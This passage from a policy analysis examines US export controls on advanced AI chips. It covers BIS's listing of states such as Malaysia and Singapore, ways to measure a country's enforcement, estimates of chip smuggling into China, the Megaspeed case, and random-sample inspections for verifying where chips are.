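The listing also affects chip designers. Contract factories must presume that certain advanced chips are data-center chips, which need licences, unless the designer or the factory can show otherwise. National Law Review reports that BIS removed two ways to overcome this presumption for designers located or headquartered in the five countries. A Singaporean start-up that designs an advanced processor may therefore have more trouble getting it made, even if it has never imported an Nvidia chip.

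#### What BIS considers when it reviews an application

National Law Review's summary of the rule comes closest to an official list of what a state should do. BIS will consider how a sale would affect American security and foreign policy, "the effectiveness of each country's export control regime," and how closely the country works with BIS to enforce the rules.

The second and third factors are well chosen, because a state can influence both and both bear on diversion. They also apply to every application from the country, so if Malaysia improves its export controls, all Malaysian importers should benefit, including those that have never dealt with BIS.

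But these factors fall well short of a verifiable condition. They include no threshold for an effective regime and no deadline for reaching it. Coordination also depends partly on BIS, since a government can only answer the requests BIS sends. The first factor is broad enough to outweigh the other two, so BIS could refuse an application from a country with excellent enforcement over an unrelated dispute.

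A listed government can't reliably infer its standing from approval rates, because they also depend on who applies. If BIS approved 40 percent of Malaysian applications in 2027 and 70 percent in 2028, the increase could mean that Malaysia's reforms were working, but it could equally mean that the weakest applicants had stopped applying. BIS could resolve the ambiguity by telling the government how much its controls had counted in each decision.

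#### Getting off the list, and being added to it

The summaries of the rule in National Law Review and Legal 500 describe no test or procedure for removing a country from the list. BIS can still remove one by amending its regulations, which is how it changed the UAE's status in July. Removal therefore depends on an American decision whose criteria the listed government doesn't know.

The government has one formal opportunity to ask for criteria. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but BIS may still revise it and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. Malaysia or Singapore could propose, for instance, that BIS remove any country in which inspectors have found a given share of imported chips at their declared addresses for two years running. BIS wouldn't have to agree, but a refusal might show what it wants instead.

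Adding a country is simpler. The Secretary of Commerce can do it after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened further consequences for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status in the US export control system
- blacklisting and temporary export bans for the foreign persons involved

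The last of these would hit the people and companies responsible, but the other three would affect a whole country. Import restrictions could harm industries that have nothing to do with AI, such as furniture or clothing, and a government may fear them more than losing access to chips.

A government that knows about a smuggling ring and leaves it alone clearly "tolerates" evasion. The word is harder to apply to a government that has too few inspectors to find the ring. If BIS treats both the same way, a weak but willing government could lose access when it most needs help. But if BIS excuses every government that says it didn't know, governments will have a reason not to look. A fair test would be what the government did after it received credible evidence, because by then it could no longer claim ignorance.

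### How the listed states have responded

On the day BIS released the rule, a Singapore government spokesperson stressed the country's rule of law and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The government said it was discussing the details with the American authorities and talking to affected companies. Singapore had a particular reason to respond quickly, because Megaspeed, a cloud company accused of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, has its headquarters there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

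Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her government was prepared for the rule and would examine companies, especially data centers, more closely because it did not want to become a transit point for chips bound for China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effects.

Malaysia has gone further in public. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that Malaysia would comply with the rules and was tightening its controls, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The United States had blacklisted three companies it described as Malaysian. Malaysia replied that only two were, but promised to tell data center operators not to host any of the blacklisted firms, lease space to them or provide them with services. Amir also said Malaysia had not approved the shipments in question.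 Even if that is true, it isn't entirely reassuring, because a state with effective controls would want to know how the shipments had moved without its approval.

Some of this cooperation began before the listing. Ang reports that Indonesian officials had raided a company's office earlier in the year in an inquiry the FBI requested, and that on 13 November Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether imported chips had left the country again. BIS listed both countries three days later. It may have thought they had done too little, or it may have been reacting to chips that had already disappeared. The reason matters because other governments will be less willing to investigate if they expect BIS to treat the evidence they uncover as grounds for listing their countries.

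The direct economic cost of the listing may be modest. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, expected Malaysia to lose more than any other country in Southeast Asia, but in its worst case, Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 would be only 0.19 percentage points lower. That case assumes six months of disruption to data centers and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. Amir also said that the companies running Malaysia's largest data centers are mostly Western, and the American ones can use the exemption.

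A loss of this size might not persuade a government to spend heavily on enforcement. The threat of import restrictions is probably a stronger incentive. Malaysia's economy grew by 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, partly because demand for AI-related products pushed exports to a record. Data center and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of the year, and the investors in those projects will want to know whether Malaysia's status could fall further.

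### Preventing diversion and paying for access

American officials have asked for, or given weight to, very different things in these cases. Some reduce the chance that chips go missing, while others mainly bring the United States money or political support.

| Condition or stated reason | Whom it concerns | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Effective export controls | The five listed states | Preventing diversion |
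| Coordination with BIS on enforcement | The five listed states | Preventing diversion |
| A good compliance record | Emirati companies seeking approval | Preventing diversion |
| Physical security and customer checks | Recipients in China | Preventing diversion and unauthorised remote use |
| Becoming a US company | G42 and Core42 | Partly legal control, partly alignment |
| An American parent company | Buyers in the five listed states | Partly legal control, partly an advantage for American firms |
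| Support for US military aims | The UAE | Political alignment |
| Matching investment | The UAE | Investment in the United States |
| Enough chips for American customers | Companies selling to China | Protecting American buyers |

There is a serious security argument for considering a state's political alignment. Export controls and customs inspections can stop a smuggler from deceiving the government, but they offer no protection if the government decides to share its chips with a restricted country. A state's alliances and military cooperation are better evidence of whether it would do that than a clean record against smuggling.

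Alignment is an unstable condition for access because a new government, or a new American president, could end a partnership while the chips it justified are still running. Officials can also easily expand what alignment requires. If they can count support for a military operation as a reason for better access, they could later ask for a vote at the United Nations or a trade concession, and the candidate would never know when it had done enough. A supplier could limit this by naming the commitment it wants, such as a treaty that forbids passing chips to restricted countries, and treating it as one condition among several.

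The UAE's investment in American data centers can work as a kind of collateral, since the United States could freeze or restrict those assets if the UAE broke its promises. It also keeps more computing power in the United States, which the Biden administration had sought through the AI Diffusion rule. And auditors can verify investment more easily than they can track missing chips, provided both sides agree on what counts as investment.

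But the investment does very little to stop diversion. A trader in Dubai who wants to resell servers to China doesn't own the Emirati government's assets in Texas, so he loses nothing if the United States freezes them. Threatening to freeze them only gives the government a reason to catch him, and threatening to reduce the UAE's supply of chips would do that just as well.

It is also hard to know how much of the investment is new. When BIS announced the promotion, it put Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. A country that already invests on this scale could describe projects it had planned anyway as matching investments. The United States would then have given up some control over its chips without getting anything extra.

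Collateral can also make the supplier less willing to enforce its conditions. If the UAE is paying for data centers in several American states, a president who wants to demote it has to consider the possible harm to jobs and construction projects there. The larger the investment, the greater that harm would be. An importer that had promised only to accept inspections would have no such leverage.

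Finally, investment conditions favour wealthy states. A country with reliable customs officers but little capital could not match the required investment, while a rich one could offer money instead of making inconvenient reforms. A supplier may reasonably charge for access to something scarce, but it should state the price separately from its judgement about security. Otherwise, neither the candidate nor the supplier's allies can tell whether a promoted state is trustworthy or has only paid.

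The UAE will soon test how the United States handles compliance and investment together. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by the time their approvals lapse in April 2027, they will have to apply through the advisory process, and BIS will have to judge their compliance record while the UAE government is investing in American data centers.

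## Can a state's enforcement of export controls be measured?

When companies in a country apply for chips, BIS will consider how effective that country's export controls are, but it has not said how it will judge them. A supplier could measure much of this by assessing separately the country's laws, its capacity to apply them, the action its officials take and their cooperation with other governments. A single score would not show whether a country's weakness was outdated laws or a lack of inspectors.

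### Law, capacity, action and cooperation

Law is the easiest of these to check. A control list names the goods that need a permit, so a supplier would first check whether it includes advanced AI chips. A catch-all power lets officials stop unlisted goods if they suspect a dangerous use. A law that covers only ordinary exports misses goods that cross the country in transit, or change ships or planes there (transshipment), without formally entering it. It also misses sales that a company brokers between two other countries without handling the goods.

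The table lists indicators a supplier could use. The 60-day limit comes from a 2022 BIS policy, and the other figures are only examples.

| Layer | Indicators | Who could confirm them, apart from the state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI chips on the control list; a catch-all power; permits for transit, transshipment and brokering | Any lawyer who reads the published text | Officials may not apply the law |
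| Capacity | Licensing and customs staff per 10,000 imported chips; a register of imports | Auditors who compare the register with sellers' shipping records | Trained staff may have orders to look elsewhere |
| Action | Inspections, seizures and prosecutions; share of credible tips that officials investigate within 90 days; fines compared with the value of the goods | Court records; the governments that sent the tips | Counts depend on how much smuggling there is |
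| Cooperation | Share of requested end-use checks allowed within 60 days; days taken to answer questions; information shared | The supplier's log of its requests | The supplier may ask for little, or withhold what the state needs |

### Measures that already exist

*The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) ranks 200 countries and territories on how well they control strategic goods, mainly those useful for nuclear weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American non-profit, published the index, which has a maximum score of 1,300 points. Enforcement and the ability to stop the financing of weapons programmes are worth up to 400 points each, legislation and the ability to monitor trade up to 200 each, and international commitments up to 100. The average score was 579.

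The index has a clear method, and its researchers checked many governments' claims against the laws. They will give a government the full breakdown of its score on request, and several governments have used it to find gaps. BIS offers the five countries it listed in November nothing comparable.

However, many of the enforcement indicators are indirect. The team couldn't systematically find out whether companies could report their own export violations to the authorities, so it counted whether taxpayers could correct their own tax filings instead. Interpol membership earns as many points as legal authority for undercover investigations, although nearly every place in the index is a member. A country also earns points if none of its companies appears on certain American and European lists, so BIS can lower a country's score by blacklisting one firm there. A supplier that used the score to decide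 on promotion would partly be counting its own earlier decisions.

The ranking also fits poorly with American policy on chips. Singapore came 5th, ahead of Germany, yet BIS listed it as a diversion risk in November, along with Malaysia (40th) and Brazil (50th). Poland, whose buyers generally need no licence, came 42nd, below Malaysia.

The index may be measuring controls on the wrong goods, since controls on nuclear equipment don't necessarily extend to AI chips. But BIS and the index could both be right. A busy trading hub with good controls can lose more chips than a quiet country with poor ones because far more chips pass through it. Enforcement is therefore only one part of a state's diversion risk, and a high rank on the index shouldn't be enough for promotion.

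The index draws heavily on records kept under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which was passed in 2004 and calls on all states to control trade in the materials needed for weapons of mass destruction. A committee of the Council keeps a matrix for each country, a checklist of its laws and institutions based largely on the government's own reports. Albright and colleagues used the matrices the committee approved in 2020. The committee had confirmed a legal basis or body for enforcing transit law in roughly 119 countries, and for transshipment law in 88.

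A blank entry may mean only that a government has not reported its measures. The index's researchers found countries that enforced transshipment controls but had never reported doing so. A completed entry records that a law or agency exists, but not how often it is used. A government could also complete the whole matrix without controlling AI chips, since the resolution concerns weapons of mass destruction.

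BIS's policy on end-use checks produces more direct evidence. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would give a foreign government 60 days to allow a requested check on a company. If the government still prevented the check, BIS would begin adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes trade with that company harder. After another 60 days without a check, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List, a blacklist whose members usually cannot get licences.

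This policy has a threshold and a deadline, and BIS can observe the result without relying on the host government's word. It is hard on honest companies whose governments refuse to cooperate, though it also gives them a strong reason to complain to those governments. Its main limit as a measure is that it covers only access for inspectors, so a government could admit every inspector and still do nothing about smugglers.

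The number of checks alone is weak evidence of how well a state enforces export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, or about 25 per country, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Those checks covered all kinds of controlled goods, and the report does not break them down by country or give the number that governments delayed or refused.

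BIS received another $44 million for enforcement in fiscal year 2026 and began hiring more agents and overseas officers, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports. If BIS completes twice as many checks in Thailand next year, that may be because it has twice as many officers in the region. The share of requested checks that a government allows on time would better measure its cooperation.

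### Malaysia has an export permit but no import records

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The Sun's *MITI's AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* reported that an investment bank expected the rule to affect data centers only if they moved chips out of the country.

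Press reports differed even on what Malaysia's rules on AI chips covered, which should be easy to establish. Wong wrote in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* that chips entering Malaysia would also need permits. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reported that Malaysia did not require a licence to import them. A supplier should read the legal text before giving a state credit for a law.

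Export permits cover only the shipments that companies apply to make. Suppose 10,000 chips arrive in Malaysia in a year and the ministry lets 1,000 leave. Inspectors should be able to find the other 9,000 in the country. If nobody has counted the arrivals, inspectors cannot tell how many chips are missing.

Malaysia was still in roughly that position more than 16 months after it introduced the permit. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the United States for a list of buyers. Malaysia would have met a condition that required only a permit law, but its officials could not have said whether anyone was evading that law.

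The government plans to fill this gap by requiring data centers to disclose the number of chips they import, their electricity use, locations, operators and largest customers. The Digital Ministry expects to put a bill to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. The chip disclosure requirement will cover only chips under US export controls (The Jakarta Post, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*, 2026).

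Chip imports are the more useful of these figures. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains why one cannot calculate the number of chips in a building from its electricity use. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 700 watts and its B200 at 1,000 watts. Chips drawing 7 megawatts in a data center could be 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s running at full power, or a larger number doing lighter work. Cooling, memory and networking also use electricity.

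Power data could still expose a crude fraud. If a company declares 10,000 chips and its building uses hardly any electricity for months, officials have good reason to visit, although the chips may be waiting for installation. The minister has not said whether operators must report serial numbers or whether officials will inspect the buildings. Without both, an operator could declare chips it had already shipped abroad.

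Malaysia's recent action against suspected smugglers is hard to judge. On 12 November Johari said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. He could not see which law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own use in data centers, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that Malaysia was investigating the company by 18 November. Officials may have found new evidence in those six days, or they may have reacted to BIS's decision to list Malaysia on 16 November.

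### Singapore punishes deception and allows American checks

Singapore has a developed export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which follows multilateral regimes. In February 2025 a minister, Tan See Leng, told Parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls. According to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*, he added that the authorities would investigate under Singaporean law any companies that used deception to evade those controls.

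The police acted on this approach that same month, raiding 22 locations and arresting nine people. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud in a case worth US$390 million, involving servers that may have gone to China through Malaysia. The alleged crime was deceiving the suppliers, so prosecutors did not need a Singaporean ban on sending Nvidia chips to China.

Prosecuting fraud protects Singapore's reputation for honest trade, but it may not stop an exporter who tells the truth. If a chip is not on Singapore's control list, a company might be able to export it to China openly without breaking Singaporean law. A supplier that cares where its chips end up would consider this a gap in the law, however well Singapore prosecutes fraud.

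Customs inspections are also a poor measure of Singapore's enforcement because few of the chips sold to customers there enter the country. Nvidia billed about 22 percent of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but deliveries to the country made up less than 1 percent. Enforcement on the other sales depends mainly on whether Singapore's brokering controls cover AI chips and whether officials can obtain the sales documents. A country with many data centers, such as Malaysia, needs inspectors who can locate the physical chips.

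Singapore does well on access for foreign inspectors. BIS checked goods, documents and end use on site at Megaspeed in June 2025, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has since said that Singapore can facilitate more checks, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Wong also said the government knows exactly how data centers in Singapore deploy advanced chips. American officials could test this claim by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see the chips.

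But the 2025 visit did not resolve concerns about Megaspeed. The United States blacklisted the company 17 months later, citing a risk of diversion. A state should get credit for admitting inspectors whatever they find, but a supplier should not treat the visit as proof that no chips are missing.

Singapore asked the United States for some information in return, but "not all of it was forthcoming," Wong said on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. The two governments need a shared log of each request, its date and the reply. Otherwise, BIS could mark Singapore down for delays caused by waiting for American records.

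### What a number of prosecutions means

A government can have no export control prosecutions because there is no smuggling or because it isn't investigating. A rise from two prosecutions to ten could mean that smuggling has increased or that the police have become better at finding it. A promotion condition that rewarded high numbers would also encourage prosecutors to bring weak cases, and one that rewarded low numbers would encourage them to ignore strong ones.

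The Megaspeed investigation ended without charges against Alice Huang, the executive at the centre of the allegations. Singapore gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information to the police and barred her from returning. Chee argues in *Singapore did its part in this Nvidia chips controversy* that the evidence was too thin for a criminal case and that a country under the rule of law cannot hold people on suspicion. This is a fair point about why prosecutors sometimes stop, but outsiders cannot test it without knowing what evidence the police had. A count of charges would be zero for this case whether the authorities had been careful or lenient.

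Totals for fines are also hard to interpret. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that its administrative penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, which it presented as a sign of stronger enforcement. Without a single $95 million settlement with the design software company Cadence, the 2025 total would have been about $13 million. A smaller country might have one large case in a decade, so a single year's total would be even less informative there.

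Supplier states can learn more by following individual tips. A supplier could give a government ten well-documented cases and ask whether officials visited the address, obtained the shipping papers and reached a decision within 90 days in each one, and whether they explained any decision not to prosecute. A government could do well on this measure without convicting anyone, and it could not improve its result by arresting minor offenders.

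This works only if the tips are detailed enough to act on. Johari said that Malaysia had received no evidence that data center tenants had reexported chips illegally, and that it needed to know who was responsible and see the shipping manifests before it could proceed. A supplier should not expect the same response to a company's name alone as to serial numbers and dates.

A fine's size relative to the value of the goods matters more than its absolute size. In February 2026, BIS fined the equipment maker Applied Materials about $252 million, which was twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allowed, according to Miller & Chevalier. If a country's maximum fine is much smaller than the profit on a container of servers, smugglers can treat it as a business expense.

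### Does this make states enforce American law?

Singapore's objection to enforcing other countries' controls is reasonable. Its citizens have no vote on American export policy, which can change quickly. A government that blocked H200 sales to China in 2025 would have offended Beijing to enforce a policy that Washington eased in January 2026. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at a Singapore institute, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that Southeast Asian governments have tried to stay neutral between the two powers and open to investment from both.

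A state can avoid enforcing foreign law by passing equivalent rules of its own, as Malaysia did when it introduced its export permit. A Malaysian official who refuses a permit is applying Malaysian law, and the company can challenge the decision in Malaysia.

But Malaysia has tied its rules closely to American ones. The permit applies to chips of US origin, and the planned disclosure duty will apply to chips under US export controls. If BIS removes a chip from its controls, Malaysian operators will presumably no longer have to disclose it. A more independent law would set its own performance threshold and cover chips from every supplier. The American and Malaysian lists might then differ slightly, which the United States would have to tolerate.

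Equivalent rules address the legal objection better than the political one. A state that wants advanced chips has few other places to buy them, so it may feel it has little choice about which rules to pass. The United States is also pursuing alignment through trade agreements. The Bureau of Industry and Security says recent ones require several countries to align with American controls and coordinate on enforcement.

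Wong has suggested another arrangement, in which Singapore shares information and the United States does its own enforcement. This could work for inspections, and a supplier should accept it as an alternative to a matching control list. But American officials cannot search a Singaporean office by force or arrest the people in it, so the host state would still need a law against false declarations and police willing to enforce it.

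### States with little administrative capacity

A small state can look weak on every measure without being a serious risk. It may have no specialised prosecutors because it has never had a case, and no licensing office because it exports almost nothing. Albright and colleagues therefore compare similar countries. They put states that can supply strategic goods in one tier, states that smugglers might use for transshipment in a second, and the remaining 86 in a third. Only six countries in the third tier earned half the available points.

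For chips, a supplier could instead base its enforcement requirements on the number of chips in the country. In a small island state with one data center and 2,000 advanced chips, two officials with a list of serial numbers could check every chip twice a year. The state would need a law against unlicensed reexport and an agreement to admit foreign inspectors, but it would not need a customs service like Singapore's. If it later wanted 50,000 chips, the supplier could ask it to add staff before approving the increase.

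Some governments will need help to reach even this level. Indonesia has no dedicated export control regime and relies on scattered customs and trade laws, according to Wihardja, while Thailand has not fully implemented its framework. It would be unfair to reject such states permanently for lacking skills that nobody has offered to teach them. However, building a licensing office can take years, and a supplier that waited for the training to finish before judging the risk could lose the chips in the meantime, since they can leave a country in days.

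The supplier should therefore offer a state assistance before finally refusing it, but should not send a large shipment while that assistance is under way. While the supplier helps to draft laws and train officials, the state could receive a small allowance that it can already supervise. Both governments should agree at the start on a date for the first assessment, so that the state cannot remain in training indefinitely and the supplier cannot keep postponing its decision.

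Attendance at training courses should count for little in assessing a state's enforcement. The Peddling Peril Index gives points for taking part in certain American and European programmes, which at least avoids penalising countries for seeking help, but it acknowledges that more training does not necessarily mean better enforcement. A practical exercise would be more informative, such as asking newly trained customs officers to trace 50 imported servers from the port to their present location.

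The most useful help may be information about who is receiving chips. BIS will soon know from exporters' monthly reports which American-owned companies in Malaysia are receiving them, and its licence records will cover many of the other buyers. Together, the reports and records could give Malaysian customs much of the buyer list that Johari asked for. Malaysia could then begin checking addresses before its own disclosure law is ready. Sellers may object to sharing their customers' names, and a corrupt official could tell smugglers where to find the chips, so the two governments would have to limit who sees the list.

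## What can a diversion record prove?

A record of diversion contains only the cases that somebody discovered. Its length therefore depends on how much smuggling there was and on how much of it investigators found:

recorded cases = actual diversions × share detected

Suppose one state detects half of all diversions and has recorded ten, so about 20 have occurred. Another detects only 5 percent and has recorded two, which implies about 40. A supplier that promoted the second state for having fewer recorded cases would mistakenly favor the state with more diversions.

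The example is easy only because it gives the detection rates, which nobody knows in practice. If a state has ten recorded cases and detects between 10 and 80 percent of diversions, the true number could be from about 13 to 100.

The United States would look bad if states were judged by their number of diversion cases. The US Department of Justice (2026) reports that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six chip smuggling investigations. In the largest indictment, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. These figures reflect how actively American prosecutors pursue smuggling at least as much as how much smuggling takes place.

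Cases also vary enormously in size. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists allegations involving as few as six chips, for a college student, and as many as about 80,000, for Supermicro. The allegations involving Supermicro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power on the list. A supplier should therefore count missing chips rather than cases, because a state with one case may have lost far more chips than a state with ten.

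### How many chips have reached China?

The available estimates cover all chip smuggling into China, whichever countries the chips passed through. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It simulates two smuggling routes many times under different assumptions. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China.

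Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, a practice that was generally lawful until November 2026.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways and blended the results. First, it took public allegations about some 282,000 H100-equivalents and discounted them, since some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which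 gave 700,000.

Estimates of total smuggling depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply a total of under 190,000, while 10 percent would imply 1.5 million. Epoch AI based its central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are only loosely comparable to smuggling. It also gives the range of detection rates as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note. Its result is compatible with the CNAS estimate, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed much of its black-market model from CNAS.

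Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese customs counted the imports, so the import figure doesn't depend on how hard the Malaysian police looked for smuggling.

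But two customs services can disagree for innocent reasons, such as classifying the same goods differently, and smugglers can describe their goods falsely. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that a company with Nvidia servers at a Shanghai data center received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025, described as "storage chassis". If that shipment contained AI servers, comparing the two countries' server statistics would miss it.

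Tracing individual shipments gives firmer evidence but covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian statistics. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

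A supplier can't use any of these totals to rank countries, because it would need to know how many chips each country received and how many it lost. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a tool that estimates countries' shares of AI chip imports from customs records, which could help with the number received. The number lost is much harder to establish, even for a single company that two governments have investigated.

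### Megaspeed

*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. That made Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

The suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips rests largely on a gap between two counts. Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 imported chips, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not visited. Epoch AI allowed for this uncertainty by assuming that Megaspeed had diverted anywhere between zero and 50,000 chips.

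According to the official account, the US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out their on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Department of Justice later took over the criminal side of the case. The two departments' joint statement in November 2026 announced no charges and did not give the result of the check.

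Even a perfect inspection in Singapore might not have settled the matter, because the chips were supposed to be in Malaysian data centers. Inspectors in Singapore could examine invoices and question managers, but they couldn't count servers in Malaysia.

BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, did not say that any diversion had occurred. Risk is a sensible standard for stopping further sales to a company, but it is too weak a basis for recording 50,000 lost chips against Singapore or Malaysia.

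Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said that Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed after it blocked some inspections. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome, so its failure to find proof should carry little weight. The blocked inspections are more informative, though Megaspeed may have been hiding something other than smuggling.

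The evidence that restricted chips reached China is stronger than the evidence about who sent them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Chinese loan filings show a Shanghai company pledged a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips as collateral. Bloomberg entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made it. Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. The Russian trade site Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia* reports that Gigabyte later matched serial numbers to equipment it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, but did not establish how the equipment got to Shanghai.

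The owner of the rack says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers. But Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* notes that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the hardware. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips. If investigators can compare that inventory with Nvidia's shipping records, they may learn how many of the 50,000 chips are missing.

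### Sales figures point to the wrong country

It's unclear whether the Megaspeed case belongs on the record of Singapore, where the buyer was, or Malaysia, where the chips were supposed to be. Any attempt to calculate a country's diversion rate from sales has the same problem.

The clearest example is Singapore, which accounts for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue but about 1 percent of its chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says sellers ship most of the chips behind that revenue straight to customers elsewhere. The figures are getting old, since HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* dates them to 2025, before BIS restricted exports to Singapore. Press reports also disagree on whether the 1 percent refers to chips delivered to the country or chips used in it. The gap is so wide that these problems hardly affect the argument.

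Sales figures can make a country's chip losses look much larger or smaller than they are. Suppose Nvidia bills Singaporean companies for 22,000 chips and delivers 1,000 of them to Singapore. An analyst who looked for all 22,000 in Singapore would conclude that 95 percent had vanished, even if every one had gone to a lawful customer. If 100 of the 1,000 delivered chips disappeared, Singapore would have lost 10 percent of its chips, but the loss would be less than half a percent of the chips billed there.

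A supplier should count a missing chip against the country where someone last confirmed its presence. It can judge separately whether the buyer's home country knew who owned the buyer and helped investigate it. Under this rule, any chips that disappeared from Megaspeed's Malaysian sites would count against Malaysia, and the supplier would judge Singapore, Megaspeed's home country, on what its authorities knew about the company.

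### A register and a random sample

To apply that rule, someone has to know where the chips are. A national register would list each advanced chip's serial number, owner, address and arrival date. Owners would report every chip they moved, sold or scrapped. Inspectors from the supplier state could then pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.

They would not have to check many. Let *p* be the share of registered chips that is missing. If inspectors choose 300 at random, the chance that they find every one is

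(1 − *p*)^300

If 1 percent of a state's chips are missing, the probability that inspectors find every chip in a random sample of 300 is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. The probability is even lower if more are missing. So if inspectors do find all 300, the supplier can exclude a loss above 1 percent at 95 percent confidence.

| Loss that the supplier wants to exclude | Chips that inspectors must check, finding all of them | Missing chips still possible in a stock of 50,000 |
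|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 2,500 |
| 1 percent | about 300 | 500 |
| 0.1 percent | about 3,000 | 50 |

The required sample barely depends on how many chips a state has, but the number that could still be missing grows with that total. A state with 500,000 chips could pass 300 checks while about 5,000 were missing. To keep the possible loss to 500, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips.

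A few absences don't necessarily mean a state has failed. If inspectors can't find three of the 300 in the sample, the best estimate of the loss rate is 1 percent, but the true figure could be as high as about 2.6 percent. The two governments should agree in advance whether the estimate or the upper limit decides the result. The upper limit is safer for the supplier, and it gives an honest state a reason to ask for a larger sample.

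A major advantage of this test over a list of criminal cases is that its result doesn't depend on how diligent or skilled the police are, because inspectors look for the chips whether or not anyone suspects a crime.

### How the test can go wrong

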